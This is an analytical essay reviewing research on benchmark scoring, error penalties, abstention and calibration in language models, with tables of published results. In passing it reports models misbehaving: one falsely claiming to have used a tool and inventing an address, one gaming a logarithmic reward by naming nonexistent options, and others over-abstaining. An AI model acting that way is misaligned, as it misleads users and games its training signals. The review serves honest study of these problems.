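A defender of scoring reform can reply that companies favour answers partly because customers can't see how reliable those answers are. Customers notice when a chatbot declines a question, but they can't tell an invented date from a real one just by reading it. If scores showed how reliable each chatbot was, customers might accept more abstentions in return for fewer errors, which would partly reverse the commercial pressure. This is somewhat plausible, because the players in Zhou and colleagues' game learned to use accurate expressions of doubt when they had points at stake.

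For that to happen, buyers would have to see the score when they choose a product. A penalized result deep in a technical report won't influence someone who opens the chatbot already installed on their phone. Buyers would also have to trust the score, which is harder when the company selling the product ran the test. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact offers an independent alternative. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and their criteria included whether each chatbot communicated uncertainty and gave consistent answers.

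The measure also has to match what the buyer needs. Full Fact's questions cover subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, which matter to British voters, but a law firm would learn little from them about invented cases. The firm would learn more by testing the product on its own past research questions, with the search tools and settings its lawyers would use, and deducting heavily for each false citation. It could make an acceptable score a condition of the contract without waiting for public leaderboards to change.

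## Does a benchmark's score reach the model's training?

A law firm that tests chatbots on its own research questions can pick the one that invents the fewest cases, but its test doesn't change how any of them behave. A public benchmark changes their behavior only if developers respond to the scores by building or choosing their models differently, so the case for scoring reform depends on that response.

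*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper released as a preprint in September 2026, describes where a benchmark's score might reach a model's training. Its only author, Srijith Ravikumar, wrote it independently of a job at Amazon. The paper separates three decisions developers make.

| Decision | What it changes | How a benchmark could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | How the model tends to respond | The developer trains on the benchmark's questions, or changes the reward to improve the score |
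| Choice of model to release | Which of the existing models people get | The developer compares candidates by their scores |
| Product design | Instructions, search tools and default settings | Buyers ask for a better score |

According to Ravikumar, reforming benchmarks affects which model people choose. It affects training only where a benchmark is also used as training data, and it doesn't fix product decisions.

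Even when a benchmark doubles as training data, a change to its scoring reaches the model only if the developer copies that change into the training reward. Developers use the school mathematics problems in GSM8K both to compare models and to train them, but a developer who trains on those problems also writes the reward. If a leaderboard began deducting a point for each wrong answer on GSM8K, the developer could keep giving one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

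Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose among them many times before a release. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a ten-point penalty for errors. After 80 steps it declined to answer 97 per cent of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10 per cent. The reward hadn't changed, so the choice of checkpoint alone could determine whether users got a useful model or a nearly useless one.

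### What a penalty does to a ranking

Ravikumar rescored eight models' published 2024 results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, using penalties of one and two points. These correspond to confidence targets of 50 and 67 per cent. The fifth column below is calculated from the figures before it.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, among attempted answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 2 |
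|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 56% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 61% | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 89% | −55.3 | −118.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 77% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
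| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of one. With a penalty of two, o1-preview falls from first to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the models. A program that always says "I don't know" beats every model at both penalties, because a model can beat it only by being right on a larger share of its attempts than the confidence target requires. o1-preview had the highest share, at 47 per cent.

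None of the models changed, but a company choosing one of them to release by the score with a penalty of two would pick Claude 3 Sonnet over o1-preview. Its users would get 19 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 48, but they would also get 6 right answers instead of 43, and a larger share of the answers they got would be wrong.

When every model falls short of the target, a model can improve its score by attempting fewer questions, so the ranking mostly measures reluctance to answer. A milder penalty works better on a test this hard. If each error loses half a point, o1-preview scores about 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11, GPT-4o 8 and Claude 3 Sonnet −4. The more cautious Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overtakes GPT-4o, but Claude 3 Sonnet, which hardly answers, no longer wins. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking at a range of penalties, with each model's abstention rate beside it,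 which would let a developer see when a high rank mostly reflects reluctance to answer.

Penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites a finding by Gema and colleagues that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, and that 57 per cent of those on virology do. If every error in the test were a wrong answer in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 under binary scoring but only 35 with the nine-point penalty that a 90 per cent target requires. Some of the errors are ambiguous questions, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, errors in the key could lead a company that selected models by such a score to favour one that avoided virology questions.

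### What happens when training rewards only correct answers

Choosing between finished models is less effective than changing the reward used in training. Much recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and a checker gives each response a reward. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

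Suppose a model answers one question eight times. It is right once, wrong four times, and says "I don't know" three times.

| Response | Outcome reward | Compared with the average | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.375 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.625 |

With the outcome reward, training discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the errors. If none of the eight responses had been right, they would all have earned zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. So an outcome reward discourages abstention on every question the model sometimes gets right, and never encourages it. With the penalty, training encourages abstention here because the model is usually wrong when it answers. If it had been right four times and wrong once, the same penalty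 would have discouraged abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect using 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. The researchers made others by deleting everything except the final question from GSM8K problems. A second language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

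They compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often on average, and did worse even in mathematics, where they often made up the missing facts. Ravikumar cites this drop to argue that outcome rewards select against abstention. But the developers trained both reasoning models to imitate another model's worked solutions, not by rewarding right answers. The reasoning models may have picked up habits that rewards had produced in the model they imitated, but comparing two pairs of models can't show that.

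The same researchers had better evidence from Tülu 3, an open family of models with a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences generally increased abstention, though abstention fell on questions that left out necessary facts. Abstention then fell in the last stage, which used outcome rewards for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check. They found the same pattern in a larger Tülu model. This is fairly direct evidence against outcome rewards, but it complicates the case against raters, since preference training had mostly helped.

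The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. If so, they have some of the knowledge they need to abstain, and training has to teach them to act on it.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether rewarding a model for mathematics could affect its behavior on a different task. They wrote requests that needed a software tool, and gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The researchers then trained this model on GSM8K mathematics problems, using GRPO.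 As its mathematics improved, it hallucinated more often on the tool requests, although the training had involved no tools.

Ravikumar's explanation is that GSM8K training never rewards declining to answer, so the model learns always to produce an answer and does so on other tasks too. That fits the mathematics result, but another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests the explanation is incomplete. They trained two versions of the same model on tool tasks with identical data and rewards, but one version acted directly and the other had to reason first.

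| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tool provided | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool provided | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The two trained versions differ more than they should if the reward alone were responsible. The version that reasoned also learned the task much better, which might account for some of the gap. But for each hundredth of a point gained on the task, its hallucination rate with no tool rose by about 2.4 percentage points, against 1.1 for the other version. Reasoning can also increase hallucination without further training. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of another model, Qwen3-8B, its hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool rose from 36 to 57 per cent.

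The choice of training tasks may matter too. Every tool task in the training set came with the tools it needed, so the model had no practice at noticing a missing tool. A penalty for errors wouldn't provide that practice unless the developer also added impossible tasks. Yin and colleagues did something like this afterwards, using preference training to favour admissions that a tool was missing. Hallucination with no tool fell from 90.2 to 55.8 per cent, still well above its original level, and the score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

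### What happens when training penalizes errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest comparison of rewards. They trained the same models on the same questions, once with a binary reward and once with a penalty of one point per error. The binary reward gave −1 to both errors and abstentions, which has the same effect as giving both zero because GRPO subtracts the group's average and rescales the result.

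They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over all four, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| From memory, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
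| From memory, error penalty | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| With documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| With documents, error penalty | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention in both settings. When the model had to answer from memory, this reward also increased the number of wrong answers. The penalty cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than it did under the binary reward. When the model could consult documents, the penalized version gave about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the binary-reward version. If the binary-reward version had declined as many questions at random, it would have kept only about 33 correct answers per hundred, compared with the penalized version's 44, so the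 penalty had taught the model something about which questions to decline. The researchers found a similar pattern with a Qwen model.

They also varied the reward for abstaining while leaving right answers at 1 and wrong answers at −1. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering has the higher expected reward only when confidence exceeds a target of 25, 50 or 75 per cent, respectively. On CRAG, with documents, wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 per cent as the target rose. Correct answers fell slightly at first, from 57.7 to 56.6 per cent, and then more sharply, to 50.5 per cent. Because both fell each time the target rose, this is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

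The habit also transferred reasonably well to new tasks. On GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training, the penalized model got 12.7 per cent of the problems wrong, down from 16.3 per cent before training, and got slightly more right. A model trained on examples labelled "I don't know" declined 91 per cent of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4 per cent. It seems to have learned to say the phrase without learning when it was useful.

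Mohamadi and his co-authors tested a wider range of penalties. In their logic puzzles, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which. With no penalty, a small Qwen model gave wrong answers about 15 per cent of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of one, errors fell below 2 per cent, and the model abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones. It solved about 78 per cent of puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 84 per cent without the penalty. But when the researchers asked it again each time it abstained, it solved 92.5 per cent, so extra computation could recover some of the lost answers.

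With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline everything. Under that penalty, answering scores better than declining only if the model is more than 95 per cent likely to be right, and a model that is still learning the puzzles rarely is. Once all its responses to a question are "I don't know", it has no better response to learn from. The model with a penalty of ten was probably close to getting stuck in the same way at step 80. A developer who copied a harsh penalty from a leaderboard into training could therefore end up with a model that never answers, even if training with a milder penalty would have produced one that did well on that leaderboard.

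The trade-off was milder when the researchers gave a larger model difficult competition problems from MATH. The figure for correct answers with a penalty of ten is calculated from the other results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

A penalty of one nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Raising it to ten removed another 3.5 errors per hundred problems but also about 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues report a similar trade-off on medical questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on.

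### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to say how likely its answer is to be right, and leave the decision about whether to use it until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

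p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. It is then p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. It loses 0.81 points for a wrong birthday given with 90 per cent confidence, but 0.01 for one given with 10 per cent confidence.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. The researchers also tried a logarithmic version, which likewise rewards honest confidence. If it weights accuracy and confidence equally, an answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right has a negative average reward. The model can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. In a toy prediction task, it did this by almost always naming an option that didn't exist, which gave it perfect calibration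 and zero accuracy. With the squared formula, it got 34.4 per cent right and its average calibration error was about 2 points.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on more realistic tasks. With the confidence reward, a Qwen model's first answer was right 55 per cent of the time on medical diagnosis, against 50 per cent with the ordinary outcome reward. It did slightly worse on questions with missing information (17 against 19 per cent) and on programming (27 against 29 per cent).

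They then trained the model to give several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40 per cent and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30 per cent each. On diagnosis, its three answers included more correct ones on average, but its first answer was right only 43 per cent of the time. Such a list may be more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order than a single guess or "I don't know", but a benchmark that accepts only one answer or an abstention gives no credit for it.

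Stated confidence would let companies set a high target in a medical product and a low one in a quiz game without training two models. But Mohamadi and his co-authors found that their penalized models scored higher than a model trained in this way whenever the scoring penalized errors. They were testing their own method against a rival's, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### From a leaderboard to a training reward

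These experiments support penalizing errors in training much more directly than they support penalizing them on leaderboards. The researchers changed the reward themselves, and no leaderboard had to change first. Their models were small, mostly with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Many of the TruthRL researchers worked at Meta, and they developed the method while the prominent benchmarks still overwhelmingly used binary scoring.

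A leaderboard could still affect whether a company adopts such a method. Suppose a company were choosing between the two trained versions of Llama that could consult documents. Under binary scoring, the careful version scores 44.4 and the other 52.2, so a company that advertises its accuracy might well reject the careful one. With any penalty above about 0.27 points per error, the careful version scores higher. This is the most plausible way for a benchmark to affect a model's behaviour. The leaderboard changes which reward looks successful, the company adopts that reward, and training on it changes the model.

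The experiments give good evidence for the last step but none for the first two. The pressure will also vary from task to task. On the MATH problems, the careful model lost only one point of accuracy, so a company could have adopted the penalty with little effect on its leaderboard score under binary scoring.

Ravikumar argues that methods like these will stay isolated unless leaderboards change, and points out that earlier efforts to report more than accuracy didn't create the necessary incentive. HELM, for example, also measured calibration. Ravikumar takes this failure as a reason for a stronger reform, in which abstention affects the main ranking. But the earlier efforts would also have failed if leaderboards had little influence on how companies train their models.

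### Whether laboratories needed the benchmarks to change

If companies taught their models to abstain while benchmarks still used binary scoring, reforming the scoring can't be necessary for teaching abstention. Ravikumar calls this the strongest objection to the paper's position, and accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through post-training aimed at honesty. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, but its SimpleQA table offers some support for the objection. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions, and Anthropic released them in March 2024, before SimpleQA existed and long before Kalai and colleagues proposed their reform. OpenAI later made a similar change between o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5 models.

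These examples show that a company can make a model abstain often without any change to the main benchmarks, but not that it can make a model abstain well, since the two smaller Claude 3 models were wrong on more than three quarters of the questions they attempted. TruthRL is better evidence that a model can be trained to abstain well, because its penalty reduced the share of attempted answers that were wrong as well as total errors. But it was a research project, so it doesn't show what companies will choose to do with the models they sell.

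Ravikumar replies that benchmark reform is "necessary, not sufficient", but for a narrower purpose than reducing hallucination in general. He starts from the theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, described earlier, that an AI which always answers and treats rewordings of a question alike must sometimes be wrong. Ravikumar conjectures that post-training helps when a model recognizes its own uncertainty, but not when it wrongly believes it knows the answer. The claim of necessity depends largely on this conjecture because, as Ravikumar acknowledges, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models.

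Even if the conjecture is right, reforming benchmarks doesn't seem to be the missing step. A model that has high confidence in a false birthday will state it whether the penalty for a wrong answer is zero or nine points. The model's estimate of its own reliability has to improve, and a developer can reward that in training, as Damani and colleagues did, whatever the leaderboards measure. A leaderboard that penalized wrong answers would make the improvement more valuable to the company, which is a good reason to want one, but it isn't necessary.

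Ravikumar deserves credit for stating what would change the paper's conclusion. If post-training without scoring reform brought the remaining error below 10 per cent on a suitable test of abstention, Ravikumar would treat reform as a complement to post-training instead of a prerequisite. The test would have to include questions that are impossible to answer for reasons outside the model, such as what time it is when the model has no clock.

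Some models already come close on questions of this kind. In further tests by Yin and colleagues, the ordinary version of Kimi K2, a large open model from China, hallucinated on only 1.0 per cent of requests when it had no tool, and its reasoning version on 4.4 per cent. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 15.5 and 21.3 per cent, so neither version would pass on both kinds of request. Some leaderboards now penalize errors, so a developer whose new model passed would also have to show that those leaderboards hadn't influenced its training.

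## Can models act on a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in a benchmark's instructions. This can reduce hallucination only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful and decline more of them as the penalty rises, and a model can have either ability without the other.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions. It has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 500 of them, 60 per cent on 200 and 20 per cent on 300. If it answers everything, it makes 25 + 80 + 240 = 345 errors. A penalty of three points sets the confidence target at 75 per cent, so the model should answer only the 500 easiest questions. It then makes 25 errors but gives up 180 correct answers.

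| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 655 | 345 | 0 | −380 |
| Declines half the questions at random | about 328 | about 172 | 500 | about −190 |
| Declines whenever its chance is below 75% | 475 | 25 | 500 | 400 |
| The same, but wrongly sure of 100 of the hardest | 495 | 105 | 400 | 180 |

Declining at random gives the same abstention rate as following the target but scores about 590 points lower. In the last row, the model follows the rule but is overconfident in its answers to 100 hard questions, which adds 80 errors.

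A model that acts on the penalty would answer 700 of these questions at a 50 per cent target, 500 at 75 per cent and none at 99 per cent, whereas a model that is merely cautious would decline about the same number at every target.

### Telling models what an error costs

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how their answers to multiple-choice questions would be scored. In the harshest of the four main settings, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost eight and declining earned nothing, so answering was better than declining only if the chance of being right was above about 89 per cent. On GPQA's science questions, where declining every time would have scored zero, the models averaged −3.47 points per question, compared with −3.66 when they weren't told the penalty.

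The models also declined some questions when even a blind guess would have gained points on average. This happened when a right answer earned eight points and a wrong one lost only one, which made a blind guess among four options worth an average of 1.25 points. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never gain points, yet the models declined only 6 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions.

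Newer models did no better in a similar test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 points on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven frontier models about penalties of 1 to 100 points, abstention also stayed near zero, although a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent confident.

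Kalai and colleagues' case study was somewhat more encouraging. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that four frontier models abstained more often as the stated target rose, but at targets of 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored below a program that always abstains. Kalai and colleagues offered a credit for abstaining, whereas Wang and Mohamadi deducted points for errors. The same decisions are optimal under both schemes, but models may respond to the two differently.

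Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the credit has much more effect. They ask the model for an answer with a confidence score and tell it that a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer minus one and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p must exceed 70 per cent. The prompt also includes five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

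They tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The figures below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45.3% | 51.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 55.5% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 47.9% | 22.7% | 29.4% |
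| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 30.5% | 65.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 21.7% | 23.0% | 55.3% |

Without retraining, each model avoided between 22 and 43 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost eight or nine right ones. The researchers also asked for a best guess whenever a model declined. These guesses showed that GPT-5 mini had declined 64 per cent of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19 per cent of those it would have got right. A well-designed prompt can therefore prevent many errors that a model makes by default.

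But GPT-5 mini did not follow the stated scoring when deciding whether to answer. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, which moves the confidence target from 70 to over 99 per cent. The share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8 to 42.5 per cent, and it still answered 69 per cent of the questions. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points did reduce that share, to 28.5 per cent. With that credit, however, even a right answer scores less than abstaining, and GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the right answers it was capable of giving.

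The five principles give general advice about honesty and contain no numbers. Adding them to the original payoffs still cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 68 to 56 per cent, a larger effect than increasing the penalty a hundredfold. Wording can also make a model decline far too often. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it declined 99.8 per cent of the questions.

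*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows the same thing with Kalai and colleagues' own wording. It tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a 75 per cent target, they abstained on 20 per cent of the questions on average. Adding one line, which told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", raised this to 91 per cent. Raising the target from 50 to 90 per cent *lowered* abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one target and then answered it at a stricter one, which could not happen if they were consistently comparing a fixed confidence with the target.

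In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the target while keeping the extra line changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. A leaderboard operator could mistake a model's 91 per cent abstention rate for evidence that the open rubric was working, when the model was mostly responding to the line about how to reply.

Some models respond to a confidence target stated directly as a percentage. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to answer four-option questions only if their confidence exceeded a given level. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, but it declined 47 per cent of the questions even at a level of 10 per cent, when a blind guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases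 and used the one that produced the most abstention at a level of 100 per cent. A benchmark would have to use one wording for every model, so its ranking might partly reflect which models that wording suited.

### Why the number has so little effect

The models tested by Wu and his co-authors could compare a gain with a loss when that was their only task, so arithmetic isn't the main obstacle. They seldom did so while also answering a question and judging their own answer. In a pure gambling task with the same rewards and penalties as the question-answering task, the models chose among four boxes or declined to play. In the version where playing was never worthwhile, they declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 42 per cent on GPQA questions.

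Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three prompts. They first asked the model for an answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be right, and finally gave the model its estimate and asked whether to answer under the stated payoffs. With the eight-point penalty, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05, and the average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. The reasoning model o3-mini also improved, from −1.74 to −0.52. Combining the three steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores.

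A developer can also decide for the model whether to answer. Wang and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with the target and withheld answers whose confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of ten points or more, this raised the ten models' average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.73 to −0.19. About three quarters of the loss relative to always abstaining therefore came from the models' failure to act on their own stated confidence.

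The remaining quarter came from overconfidence. All ten models still scored below zero, which couldn't happen on average if their stated confidence were accurate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89 per cent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 50 percentage points.

The small open models had trouble even when they didn't have to estimate anything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told that the probability was 70 per cent should give the answer at a target of 50 per cent and withhold it at 90 per cent. On average, the models' decisions shifted by less than 4 per cent of what the rule requires. The shift was about 18 per cent when the prompt contained no actual question, so the presence of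 an answer seems to interfere, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Developers could train models to follow stated targets, but early attempts have not worked reliably. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one that varied the target in the prompt during training and set the penalty to match, but the model still hallucinated about as often at every target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes another, in which a version of OLMo 3 7B was trained on examples with targets of 50 and 90 per cent. It answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent target but only 17 per cent at an easier target of 30 per cent, which it hadn't seen in training. At a 75 per cent target it answered 1 per cent of questions, but at least 93 per cent when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. When trained on four targets, it abstained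 steadily more often as the target rose, but asking for a short reply still made it answer almost every question.

### How well models can spot their own errors

Research on how well models can estimate their own accuracy predates the argument about benchmarks. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, researchers still use two measures that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The first is the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. The second is the model's estimate, made before answering, of whether it can answer correctly.

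Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, called the temperature, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In more recent work on the four open model families, preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. After a temperature adjustment, calibration was about as good as before the training. The training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information it contained, so some overconfidence is easy to correct.

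However, a correction that works on one set of questions may fail on another. The same study fitted a correction on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA. With a target of 75 per cent, the corrected confidence was high enough to accept 29 per cent of the answers, but so many of these were wrong that always abstaining would have scored higher. A company whose users ask about unfamiliar subjects could have the same problem.

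A model's internal signals can also mislead it in particular cases. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had internal signals for "known entities" that suppressed its tendency to decline a question. These signals could misfire when the model recognized a name but did not know the requested fact. The model might then be more likely to make up a birthday for a moderately well-known engineer than for an unknown one.

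How researchers measure confidence also matters. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence, then let them withdraw each answer. The probability a model assigned to its chosen option was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 62 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and test. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer in only 51 to 68 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. It predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

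Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how ready a model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. This weakens the case for relying on stated confidence, as I-CALM and Wang's correction do, although doing so improved results in both. Kumaran found a similar gap between commitment and correctness in four reasoning models.

An earlier experiment shows that a confidence signal can control abstention without being very accurate. Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity along a direction that separated its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. The model declined to answer 66.5 per cent of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent when pushed towards high confidence. Yet its accuracy on the questions it answered was only slightly higher in the low-confidence condition, at 59 per cent compared with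 54 per cent. If the signal had been good at identifying errors, answering only a third of the questions should have raised accuracy much more.

GPT-4o did similarly poorly when it could decline questions in the same study. It gave 23 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than when it answered everything, but also 34 fewer right ones. Declining the same number at random would have removed about 21 wrong answers and 36 right ones. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which probably made the model decline too many.

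More recent models can also do somewhat better than chance. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on questions about common misconceptions. In its method, a model lists the information that a question requires, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent of all questions, but right answers fell from about 87 to 79 per cent. The models lost nearly two right answers for each error they avoided, so the method raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about two points.

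Şenol also found that raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point, because few ratings were below 0.8. This test didn't include a stated penalty, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude 5 Sonnet would follow one better than the models Wang tested.

### Which errors each remedy can remove

The 345 errors in the example at the start of this section need different remedies. Suppose the model is overconfident about 100 of the hardest answers and judges the rest correctly.

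| Errors | Number | What would remove them | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the model already rates below the target | 240 | Acting on the penalty | 160 |
| Hard questions on which it is wrongly sure | 80 | Better estimates of its own reliability | 20 |
| Occasional mistakes on the easiest questions | 25 | Better knowledge or search | None |

A scoring change could remove the first 240 errors without teaching the model any new facts. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday are probably errors of this kind, and GPT-5 mini's results with I-CALM suggest that such errors are common. But stating the penalty in the question will seldom be enough for current models. Developers would have to train models to act on the penalty, split the decision into steps, or apply the target outside the model. A reformed benchmark could at most give developers a reason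 to do so.

Avoiding the next 80 errors requires better calibration, but lowering the model's confidence on every question might not be enough. Suppose the model has the same high confidence in its 100 hard answers as in its 500 easy ones. It would be right on 495 of the 600, or 82.5 per cent. If a developer lowered its confidence to 82.5 per cent, the model would be well calibrated overall, but under a 75 per cent target it would still answer all 600 questions and make all 105 errors. To do better, it has to distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones, which is difficult when a familiar name sets off a false signal or a common association outweighs the decisive detail in a question.

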